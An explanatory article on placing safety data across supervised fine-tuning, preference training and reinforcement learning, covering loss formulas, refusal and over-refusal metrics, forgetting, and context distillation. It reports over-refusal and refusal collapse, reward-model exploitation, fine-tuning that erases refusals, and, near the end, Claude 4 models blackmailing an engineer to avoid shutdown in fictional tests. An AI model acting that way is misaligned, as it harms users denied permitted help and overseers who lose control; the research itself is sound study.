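# Where to put safety data: supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning

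## Post-training stages and the safety data used in each

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers.

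Post-training is also when developers usually decide how the assistant should respond to requests for help with something harmful. It runs in stages, most often supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference training, then reinforcement learning (RL). Each stage can use safety data, meaning training examples, preference pairs or prompts meant to teach a model how to respond to harmful or risky requests. All the stages adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so a later stage can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one. Developers have to decide which stages get safety data, and how much.

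OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses, trained a second model to score responses, and then used RL to raise the fine-tuned model's scores while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour.

### One harmful request at each stage

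Suppose a developer has collected this request: "Write a text message that looks like it comes from a bank and gets people to reply with their PIN."

In SFT the developer supplies the request together with a complete response, perhaps two sentences that decline to write the message and offer to explain how to spot such scams. Training makes that response more probable, token by token. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

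$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the written response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The sum covers only the response because, as Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write refusals but not requests for scam messages.

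The formula has no term for a bad response, so the scam message loses probability only because the refusal gains some and the total must stay at one. SFT also depends heavily on what else is in the dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a work on multilingual safety training, builds the data by sampling three answers from the model for each harmful prompt and two for each benign one, and uses a system instruction to force one further refusal. It also adds short harmless requests. Without them, short commands that begin with "Write" or "Explain" would appear in the safety data almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse the phrasing.

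Preference training uses a preference pair: the same request with two responses, the refusal marked as better and the scam message marked as worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains directly on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w-d_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

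The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$, and $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood after SFT, so $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how much more or less likely each response has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the scam message, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the weights.

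The loss depends only on the gap between $d_w$ and $d_l$, so it would fall even if the refusal became less likely, as long as the scam message's likelihood dropped more. Some developers therefore add an SFT term on the preferred response, which Lambert describes as a way to keep that text likely in absolute terms.

The pairs in real datasets are often less clear-cut than a refusal paired with a scam. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public at every stage. Many of its pairs take the better response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the worse one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. Both models may refuse the PIN request, in which case the pair shows how to refuse but not whether to. Training on comparisons can still help when imitating the better responses alone does harm. When Ettinger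 and colleagues continued SFT on only the better responses, a development model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Those scores come mostly from reasoning and coding tests, so they aren't direct evidence about refusals.

In RL the developer supplies the request and no response at all. The model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training shifts probability towards those that score higher. The standard objective, here something to maximise, is

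$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model in training wrote $y$. The second term is the KL penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses, and it grows as the model comes to favour text that the reference model would rarely write.

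In reinforcement learning, the result depends on the reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that is higher for less helpful responses to harmful requests and for more helpful responses to harmless ones. For harmful requests, the final answer counts for three quarters of the score and the reasoning before it for one quarter. For harmless requests, a missing answer receives no reward. If the reward covered only harmful requests, the easiest way for the model to score well would be to refuse nearly everything, which is known as refusal collapse.

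Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the RL objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the reference model refuses the PIN request one time in five, and a refusal earns 1 and the scam message 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the ideal model refuses about 65% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 practically always. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving this formula for the reward and putting the result into a model of how people choose between two responses; $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same request. So DPO and RL can share a target. They differ in where the text comes from, since DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and RL from whatever the model currently writes.

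RL's dependence on the model's own responses limits it. Many current methods score a group of responses to one prompt and reward each relative to the group's average. If every response complies with a harmful request, they all get the same score and the weights don't change. If a model refuses 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no refusals. Latif and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a safety instruction to the prompt during training and removing it for testing. SFT avoids the problem because the developer writes the refusals. The KL term is optional in practice. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from their RL runs to allow larger changes and reported no instability.

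### How researchers measure safety

The most direct measure is the unsafe rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, nearly always another language model, marks as harmful help. Latif and colleagues define it as the average of $h_j(x,y)$, which is 1 when judge $j$ finds substantive assistance in response $y$ to harmful request $x$ and 0 otherwise. They point out that the rate is specific to the judge, prompts, inference mode and sampling settings used. It also depends on which text the judge reads. A reasoning model can write a scam message in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its answer, so Latif and colleagues report one rate for answers alone and another that counts harmful help in either the reasoning or the answer. They don't count a missing answer as a refusal when the model reaches its length limit before answering.

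A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A high rate is usually good on harmful requests, but refusing harmless ones is over-refusal. Lambert's example is a user who asks how to kill a Linux process and receives a lecture on harming living beings. The standard test is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none, but adding a safety instruction to its system prompt raised full refusals to 9.6% without any training. The over-refusal rate should be calculated on the safe prompts alone, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains.

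Automated methods for detecting refusals can give very different results. The oldest method searches for stock openings such as "I'm sorry". In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), this string matching found refusals in 53.5% of one model's responses to unsafe XSTest prompts, while *WildGuard* (2024), a widely used judge model, found them in 97.5% of the same responses. WildGuard is much better than string matching, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 89.5% of XSTest responses. Much of the disagreement concerned partial compliance, where a model gives some of what the user asked for. *OR-Bench* (2024), a set of 80,000 over-refusal prompts, warns against treating refusal as binary, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) makes partial refusal a separate category.

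A model that refuses every prompt has an unsafe rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so either rate alone can mislead. Combined scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they depend on the mix of benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, averages accuracy over several benchmarks, counting a refusal or a compliant answer as correct depending on the prompt. A model that always refuses would score 44% on XSTest but 100% on a benchmark of only harmful prompts. Reporting both rates is safer. For models trained with safety RL, it is also safer to exclude the reward model from the evaluation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does this and uses two other judges, in case the trained model had only learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

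### Which stage, what share and what order

A developer can put safety data in any of three stages. The PIN request comes with a written refusal in supervised fine-tuning, a pair of responses, one preferred over the other, in preference training, and a reward for the model's response in reinforcement learning. Many developers use the same request in more than one stage.

For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list 110,295 safety prompts among 2,152,112 in SFT (5.1%) and 26,671 among 259,922 in DPO (10.3%). Their RL mixture of 171,950 prompts has no safety category. These counts only roughly indicate how much safety training a model received, because a two-sentence refusal contains far fewer tokens than a worked mathematical solution. Refusals also appear in data not labelled as safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a keyword filter to remove stock refusals from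 its general instruction data before running its safety experiments.

Order means both the sequence of stages and the sequence of data within a stage. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several rounds of RL, with safety prompts only in the later ones. The data mixture changes between rounds to target the model's weakest behaviours. "Early" and "late" refer to position in the training pipeline. Midtraining, which continues training on documents, comes before SFT, and SFT comes before RL.

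The order of the stages varies, however. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as going through SFT, then RL, then a second, larger SFT stage, then more RL. In some 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models separately, each with its own SFT and RL, and then combine their skills in one student model by on-policy distillation. The student writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. Safety data used to train one specialist comes early for that specialist and affects the final model only through distillation.

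### What kinds of evidence exist

Theoretical results about these objectives depend on stated assumptions. For instance, the solution of the RL objective above describes a model trained to the optimum, which real runs may not reach.

Controlled experiments start from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), change the stage, proportion or order of the safety data, and hold the rest fixed. They are the best way to establish cause, at least for the models and data tested. The choice of dataset can matter as much as the method. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares several public SFT datasets for making reasoning models safer and reports consistent gains from only one, so a poor result may be due to the dataset rather than to SFT itself.

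Audits of released models measure the checkpoints that developers publish after each stage. These models are trained at full scale and people use them, but many things change between checkpoints. Latif and colleagues audited twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and caution that the branches differ in data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training. The direction of a change can also depend on the measure. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the unsafe rate of the 7B Instruct model, while Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score for that model improved slightly at the same step, from 89.5 to 89.9.

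Developers' own reports are the main source on what large training runs contain. They describe the training recipe and the finished model's scores, but they can't show that the placement of the safety data caused those scores unless the developer also trained a version with that data in a different stage.

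## What theory predicts about safety training followed by other training

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then trains it to be more helpful. How much of the refusal training should survive depends heavily on which reference model the second stage uses. This follows from applying the exact solution of the RL objective to each stage in turn.

### Two stages with a KL penalty

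Call the original model $p_0$, the safety reward $s$ and the helpfulness reward $h$. Safety training to the optimum, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards $p_0$, gives

$$\pi_1 \propto p_0\,e^{s/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to the constant $Z(x)$". If the second stage trains on $h$ and takes $\pi_1$ as its reference model, the same solution applies with $\pi_1$ in place of $p_0$:

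$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\,e^{h/\beta} \;\propto\; p_0\,e^{s/\beta}\,e^{h/\beta} \;=\; p_0\,e^{(s+h)/\beta}$$

Joint training on $s+h$ would have produced this model in one stage, and so would training on helpfulness first and safety second, because the two rewards add. But if the penalty in the second stage is relative to $p_0$, the result is $p_0\,e^{h/\beta}$, which no longer includes the safety reward. Training still starts from $\pi_1$, but the objective contains neither $\pi_1$ nor $s$, so the starting point doesn't affect the optimum.

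Suppose the original model refuses the PIN request half the time, the safety reward for refusing is $s=2$, the helpfulness reward for complying is $h=1$, and $\beta=1$. Safety training multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the model refuses 88% of the time. Helpfulness training with the updated reference then divides those odds by $e$, which lowers the refusal rate to 73%. With the old reference, helpfulness training divides the original even odds by $e$ instead, so the model refuses 27% of the time, less often than before safety training.

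In this example, the helpfulness reward favours complying with a harmful request, but many rewards wouldn't. If $h$ is the same for complying and refusing, training with the updated reference keeps refusals at 88%, while training with the old one returns them to 50%.

Updating the reference does not guarantee safety, which also depends on the strength of the penalty in the helpfulness stage. If $\beta$ falls to 0.25 in that stage, the model refuses only 12% of the time. This is still equivalent to joint training, but with helpfulness weighted four times as heavily. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether in the RL runs for Olmo 3. Without a penalty, the optimal policy never refuses when complying earns more reward.

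Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, used this structure to justify training in stages. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping safety above a minimum level, which a standard technique turns into a weight $\lambda$ on the safety reward. They proved that a developer can reach the best model under this constraint by training on helpfulness alone and then on safety, with the helpful model as the reference and a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ in the second stage. The proof relies on $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$, so it holds for the KL penalty above but not for other measures of distance. It also assumes exact rewards. When rewards are estimated from limited data, their bound on the resulting loss grows exponentially with the estimation error divided by $\beta$.

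Wachi and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, using a dataset that ranks responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. After DPO for helpfulness, DPO for safety made the model much safer and slightly less helpful. The reverse order gave broadly similar results, as the theory predicts, although some settings differed noticeably and they had no definite explanation. The first stage also used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in one order and 0.01 in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Replacing DPO in the safety stage with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, gave much worse results, which wouldn't have happened if both methods had reached the same optimum.

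A sharper test would change only the reference model in the second stage. The derivation predicts more refusals when the reference is the safety-trained model than when it is the original model. If long runs showed no difference, the exact solution would predict the results of real training poorly.

### Shared weights and a finite number of steps

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that training in sequence, however long it runs, can be worse than joint training.

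Their theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, the same order as when a company fine-tunes a model that already has preference training. They assume that the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi_{y,x}}$, where $\theta$ holds the trainable weights and $\phi_{y,x}$ is a fixed list of numbers of bounded size describing the prompt and response. This matches a language model in which training changes only the last layer. They measure how far a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses ends up above its lowest possible value, and prove that for some datasets this gap never shrinks to zero.

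The proof uses a model with one trainable number, $\theta$, one preference pair, and one SFT example with a different prompt. Lowering $\theta$ makes the preferred response in the pair more likely, and raising it makes the SFT response more likely. The best compromise is well below zero. DPO lowers $\theta$, but an equally long SFT stage then raises it back to zero or above, because nothing in the SFT loss keeps it low.

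The theorem shows that sequential training can fail, but not how often. Fernando and colleagues looked for similar conflicts between their real DPO and SFT datasets and found some signs of inconsistency, but nothing as stark as their example.

Fernando and colleagues' example does not contradict Wachi and colleagues' result, because the two rest on different assumptions. The formula in the stepwise method describes an exact optimum, assumes the model can set its answers to each prompt independently, and includes a penalty that keeps the second stage close to the result of the first. Fernando and colleagues' example has a limited number of gradient steps, one number that controls the answers to both prompts, and no reference model in the last stage. Real language models also share weights between prompts, so training on recipes and code can change the response to the PIN request even if the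 data contains no harmful requests.

Adding a KL penalty to the last stage might not solve this, because the penalty is an average over the prompts used in that stage. If they are all harmless, changing the answers to harmful ones costs nothing. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on forgetting that makes the same point:

$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

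$B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on the *old* task's prompts. The bound is loose. With 1,000-token responses, it guarantees a change of less than a tenth of the range only if $D_{\text{old}}$ is below 0.00002. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks and found that RL caused substantial forgetting. The usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, didn't prevent the forgetting, and it slowed learning of the new task. They didn't test refusals, but the same argument predicts that including harmful prompts in the penalty would preserve refusals better than using harmless prompts alone.

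Fernando and colleagues' remedy is to interleave the objectives. Their ALRIGHT method takes either a DPO step or an SFT step at random, and they proved that its gap shrinks towards zero at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. MAXRIGHT instead trains at each step on whichever objective is further from its optimum, after weighting. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B across three ways of dividing the training between SFT and DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's response better than the one in the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

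| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57–66% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Both losses at every step | 82–88% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86–88% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 84–87% | 72.4–74.2% |

Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, whereas the alternating methods added little time. In a test with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, DPO followed by SFT still favoured the SFT objective even when DPO had run five times as long. Fernando and colleagues didn't report an unsafe rate, so their results are evidence that interleaving preserves preference training in general. For safety, the theory predicts that interleaving will leave fewer unsafe responses than putting all the safety data first, given the same data and number of steps. This prediction could easily be wrong for datasets that barely conflict.

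### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than supervised fine-tuning

Forgetting may also depend on who wrote the responses used in the later stage. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model with just two kinds of output, old and new. Let $w$ be the probability it gives to the old kind. If the two kinds don't overlap, the loss for SFT on new data alone is

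$$\log\frac{1}{1-w} + \text{a term that does not depend on } w$$

This is lowest at $w=0$, so SFT removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Mixing in a fraction of old examples moves the optimal $w$ to that fraction. For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the old behaviour survives, but they assume a target that already includes it. Their model also has no prompts, so it can't represent a system that refuses harmful requests and answers all others. For safety, their analysis is mainly useful for showing why SFT on new data doesn't reward keeping an old behaviour.

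In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why RL can change a model less than SFT does, without assuming that the training target includes the old behaviour. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. RL with a pass-or-fail reward strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, so it tends towards 75% A and 25% B. SFT on demonstrations that all use method B tends towards 100% B. Both models would then always be right, but the SFT model would have moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the fully successful model closest to the original in KL divergence, even with no KL penalty in the objective.

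*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds a reason why correct demonstrations can still do damage. In the simple classifier it analyses, SFT learns the style of the demonstrations as well as their meaning, and fitting the style shifts decisions the model had got right. RL that rewards every correct style equally avoids this.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 3B learned maths, science questions or tool use through RL with almost no loss on older benchmarks, none of which measured refusals. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, SFT on the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions caused even less forgetting than RL, which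 suggests that the training responses matter more than the algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety datasets in its tests for forgetting. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, SFT lowered the average score on the other tasks by 38.5 points, while the widely used RL method GRPO left it almost unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most settings. SFT also caused little forgetting when the current model wrote new responses for each pass through the data, but it caused a lot when all the responses came from the initial model. This is good evidence that on-policy data, rather than the KL penalty, limits forgetting, although the averages combine safety with other abilities.

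KL divergence itself has predicted forgetting less reliably. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive relationship on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with six data points for each combination of model and task. The state of the model before the later training also seems to matter. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) modifies the earlier safety stage so that its gains survive later changes to the model. In tests on Mistral and Qwen models, the method with the right setting kept the safety reward higher as KL divergence grew during ordinary fine-tuning.

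Even if the on-policy argument is right, RL preserves refusals only when the new reward doesn't oppose them. According to RL's Razor, RL picks the model closest to the original among those that earn full reward. If full reward requires writing the scam message, all of those models write it. The theory therefore predicts that RL on mathematics will leave a lower unsafe rate than SFT that reaches the same accuracy, and that rewarding compliance during RL will remove refusals. If maths RL eroded refusals as much as SFT matched for accuracy, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

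### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Refusals may be unusually easy to lose because of how models learn them. The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token, so training can make the whole response very unlikely by lowering only the first of these probabilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that current safety training largely does this.

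Llama 2 7B Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests tested. The base model, which had no safety training, gave unsafe responses to 68.6% of them, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal. On harmful answers, the chat and base models differed mostly in the first few tokens.

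Neither SFT nor RL does much to prevent this shortcut. People who write SFT examples don't naturally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so it isn't trained to stop partway through one.

Later training can then undo the refusals by changing a few probabilities. Six gradient steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's unsafe rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data did less damage, but the rate was still 23.4% after SFT on dialogue summaries and 15.4% after SFT on database queries. Qi and colleagues then tested the theory by repeating the SFT on both harmless datasets with a strong constraint on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. Consistent with the theory, the unsafe rate was only 3.2% after training on either dataset, and the model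 learned the new tasks almost as well as without the constraints.

But a Gemma model stayed below 3% after ordinary SFT on the same harmless datasets, even though its refusals were just as formulaic. Shallow refusals are evidently not enough to cause safety erosion. The theory also implies that constraining only later tokens should protect refusals much less than constraining the first five.

The proposed remedy is to train on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. After SFT on 256 such examples mixed with ordinary instructions, Llama 2's unsafe rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The model also lost less safety in later SFT on harmless data, though harmful data could still undo much of the training. Preference training can make harmful tokens less likely throughout a response too. *Curriculum Learning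 for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting DPO data in stages did this, and that between tokens 20 and 100 the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, emphasize the wording of refusals more. They found that a model learns to give the same refusal to every harmful prompt about as quickly as it learns to give an arbitrary fixed sentence. They therefore compared formulaic refusals with natural responses that explain what is wrong with each request. The table shows the share of harmful responses after safety SFT and after further SFT.

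| Model and safety data | Formulaic refusals | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |

Models trained on natural responses were safer both before and after the later training, but their safety didn't clearly last better. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 percentage points with natural responses and by 26 with formulaic ones, so the natural-response model ended up safer because it started safer. On Mistral, the increases were 60 and 63 points. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts that natural responses make models safer at the start and also slow the loss of safety. Testing the second prediction separately would require models that start the later training with the same harmful share.

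## Training a safety prompt into the weights

In context distillation, the developer adds safety instructions to the prompt, collects the model's responses, and then trains the model to respond the same way without the instructions. The developer doesn't have to write a natural response to every harmful request by hand, which is slow, or use responses from another model, which can pull the trained model away from its usual way of answering.

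For the PIN request, the procedure has five steps:

1. Add instructions to the system prompt, such as "Don't help with fraud. Explain what is wrong with the request and offer a safe alternative."
2. Sample one or more responses from the model.
3. Have a judge model discard any response that still contains a scam message.
4. Delete the instructions, leaving the request and the response.
5. Train on these pairs, usually with the SFT loss.

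Step 4 matters because a model trained with the instructions still in place learns how to respond when it has them, and may not behave the same way without them. Latif and colleagues took that risk in their RL runs, removing the safety instruction only for testing.

Let $c$ be the instructions and $p_0$ the model before training. If the developer skips step 3, the average SFT loss for a request $x$ is

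$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p_0(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big] + \text{a constant}$$

This is lowest when the trained model without instructions behaves exactly like the original model with them. If the original refuses the PIN request 80% of the time when instructed, the ideal trained model also refuses 80% of the time. With filtering, if the judge catches every scam message, only refusals remain, and the ideal model always refuses.

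Context distillation also fits the theory of training in stages. The instructed model is the exact solution of the RL objective for the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x,c)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

which is high for responses that the instructions make more likely. Whether a later stage keeps this reward therefore depends on its reference model, as with any other safety reward.

### The original method and Llama 2

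Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation at Anthropic. Their loss was

$$L(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is a fixed prompt and $X$ is text from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data. They didn't sample or filter responses. The original model predicted the next token of existing text with the prompt in front of it, and the trained model learned to make the same predictions without the prompt.

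Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would have had a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. A model with this text in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the text instead raises the probability the model gives to similar documents, so it doesn't start at 64, although it continues the pattern once someone begins counting.

Their real prompt had about 4,600 words and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None of them showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. They tested the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the evaluations, but not all. Both reduced the toxicity of the models' continuations of 1,000 text openings, as scored by an automatic detector, and for toxic openings the reduction grew with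 model size. Contractors who compared answers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. The harmlessness test measured which of two prewritten responses a model favoured, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models would have written a scam message themselves.

Meta used the sampling version for Llama 2 in 2023, as the third part of its safety training, after SFT on safety examples and RL with a safety reward model. It put a short safety instruction before adversarial prompts, sampled responses, and fine-tuned the model on the prompts and responses with the instruction removed. Meta restricted the method to adversarial prompts because on ordinary prompts it made the model less helpful and increased false refusals. Even on adversarial prompts, the instruction could make a good answer worse by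 filling it with generic warnings. Meta therefore kept an answer written with the instruction only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the answer written without it. This concentrated the training on prompts that the model had been handling badly.

### Deliberative alignment

A short instruction to be safe can't specify what a company allows a model to say about fraud, medical advice or weapons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company distilled its detailed safety policies into its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

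OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, with no safety data. For each training prompt, it put the policy for the relevant category of harm into the system prompt. The PIN request would come with the policy on fraud. The model then wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model, which was also given the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and used SFT to train the model on the reasoning and the answers.

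With reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the SFT loss for one example is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x),\qquad (z,y)\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x,\text{policy})$$

The policy is included in the prompt used to generate the training examples, but not in the prompt that the trained model receives. To assign high probability to the reasoning in those examples, the model has to learn both what the policy says and which part applies, because nobody supplies the right category with a user's request.

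In the RL stage that followed, the model wrote its own reasoning and answers to safety prompts without the policy in its prompt. The same reward model, again with the policy in its prompt, supplied the reward. The policy therefore shaped both the training examples and the rewards. Earlier methods also used written rules to label or score responses, but OpenAI argues that the model then had to infer the rules from the labels, which takes more data and produces less accurate boundaries.

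The resulting o1 model refused more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a given level of over-refusal on XSTest. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. Ablations, which remove one part of the training at a time, are better evidence. From the ablations in the accompanying paper, Guan and colleagues conclude that SFT gives the model a strong starting point for reasoning about safety and that RL then refines it.

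*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) applies a similar method to a model that handles images, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to review its answers against a safety policy and revise them. Across three kinds of jailbreak, the average share of safe responses was 43.9% before training, 90.2% after SFT alone and 81.6% after RL alone. On the attack where SFT and RL differed most, RL alone reached 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5% and both together 97.0%. Without SFT, a model may rarely check the policy well enough to earn a reward in RL.

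Including safety examples in SFT can also reduce over-refusal. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) scores responses in RL against a set of written rules and uses the same rules to generate SFT examples. When RL started instead from a model fine-tuned only for helpfulness, safety remained good but over-refusal increased. A developer who tested only harmful requests could have concluded that the safety examples in SFT were unnecessary.

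Long policies may not suit every model. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues compared extensive code-like rules with illustrative cases when applying deliberative alignment to open models, which often reason less well than the o-series. They favour adding cases because a model trained on long lists of rules can follow them too rigidly.

### Responses written under instructions that are later removed

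Two responses can take the same safe action and still differ in how well they work as training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind, found while trying to stop Anthropic's Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, as they sometimes did in fictional tests. The method is the same as in the PIN example, although that example involves a user's harmful request and this one involves an AI agent's own conduct.

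The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They sampled responses, used a judge to remove those in which the assistant took the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. They then tested the model for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Every training example showed the assistant behaving well in a scenario much like those in the tests, but the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

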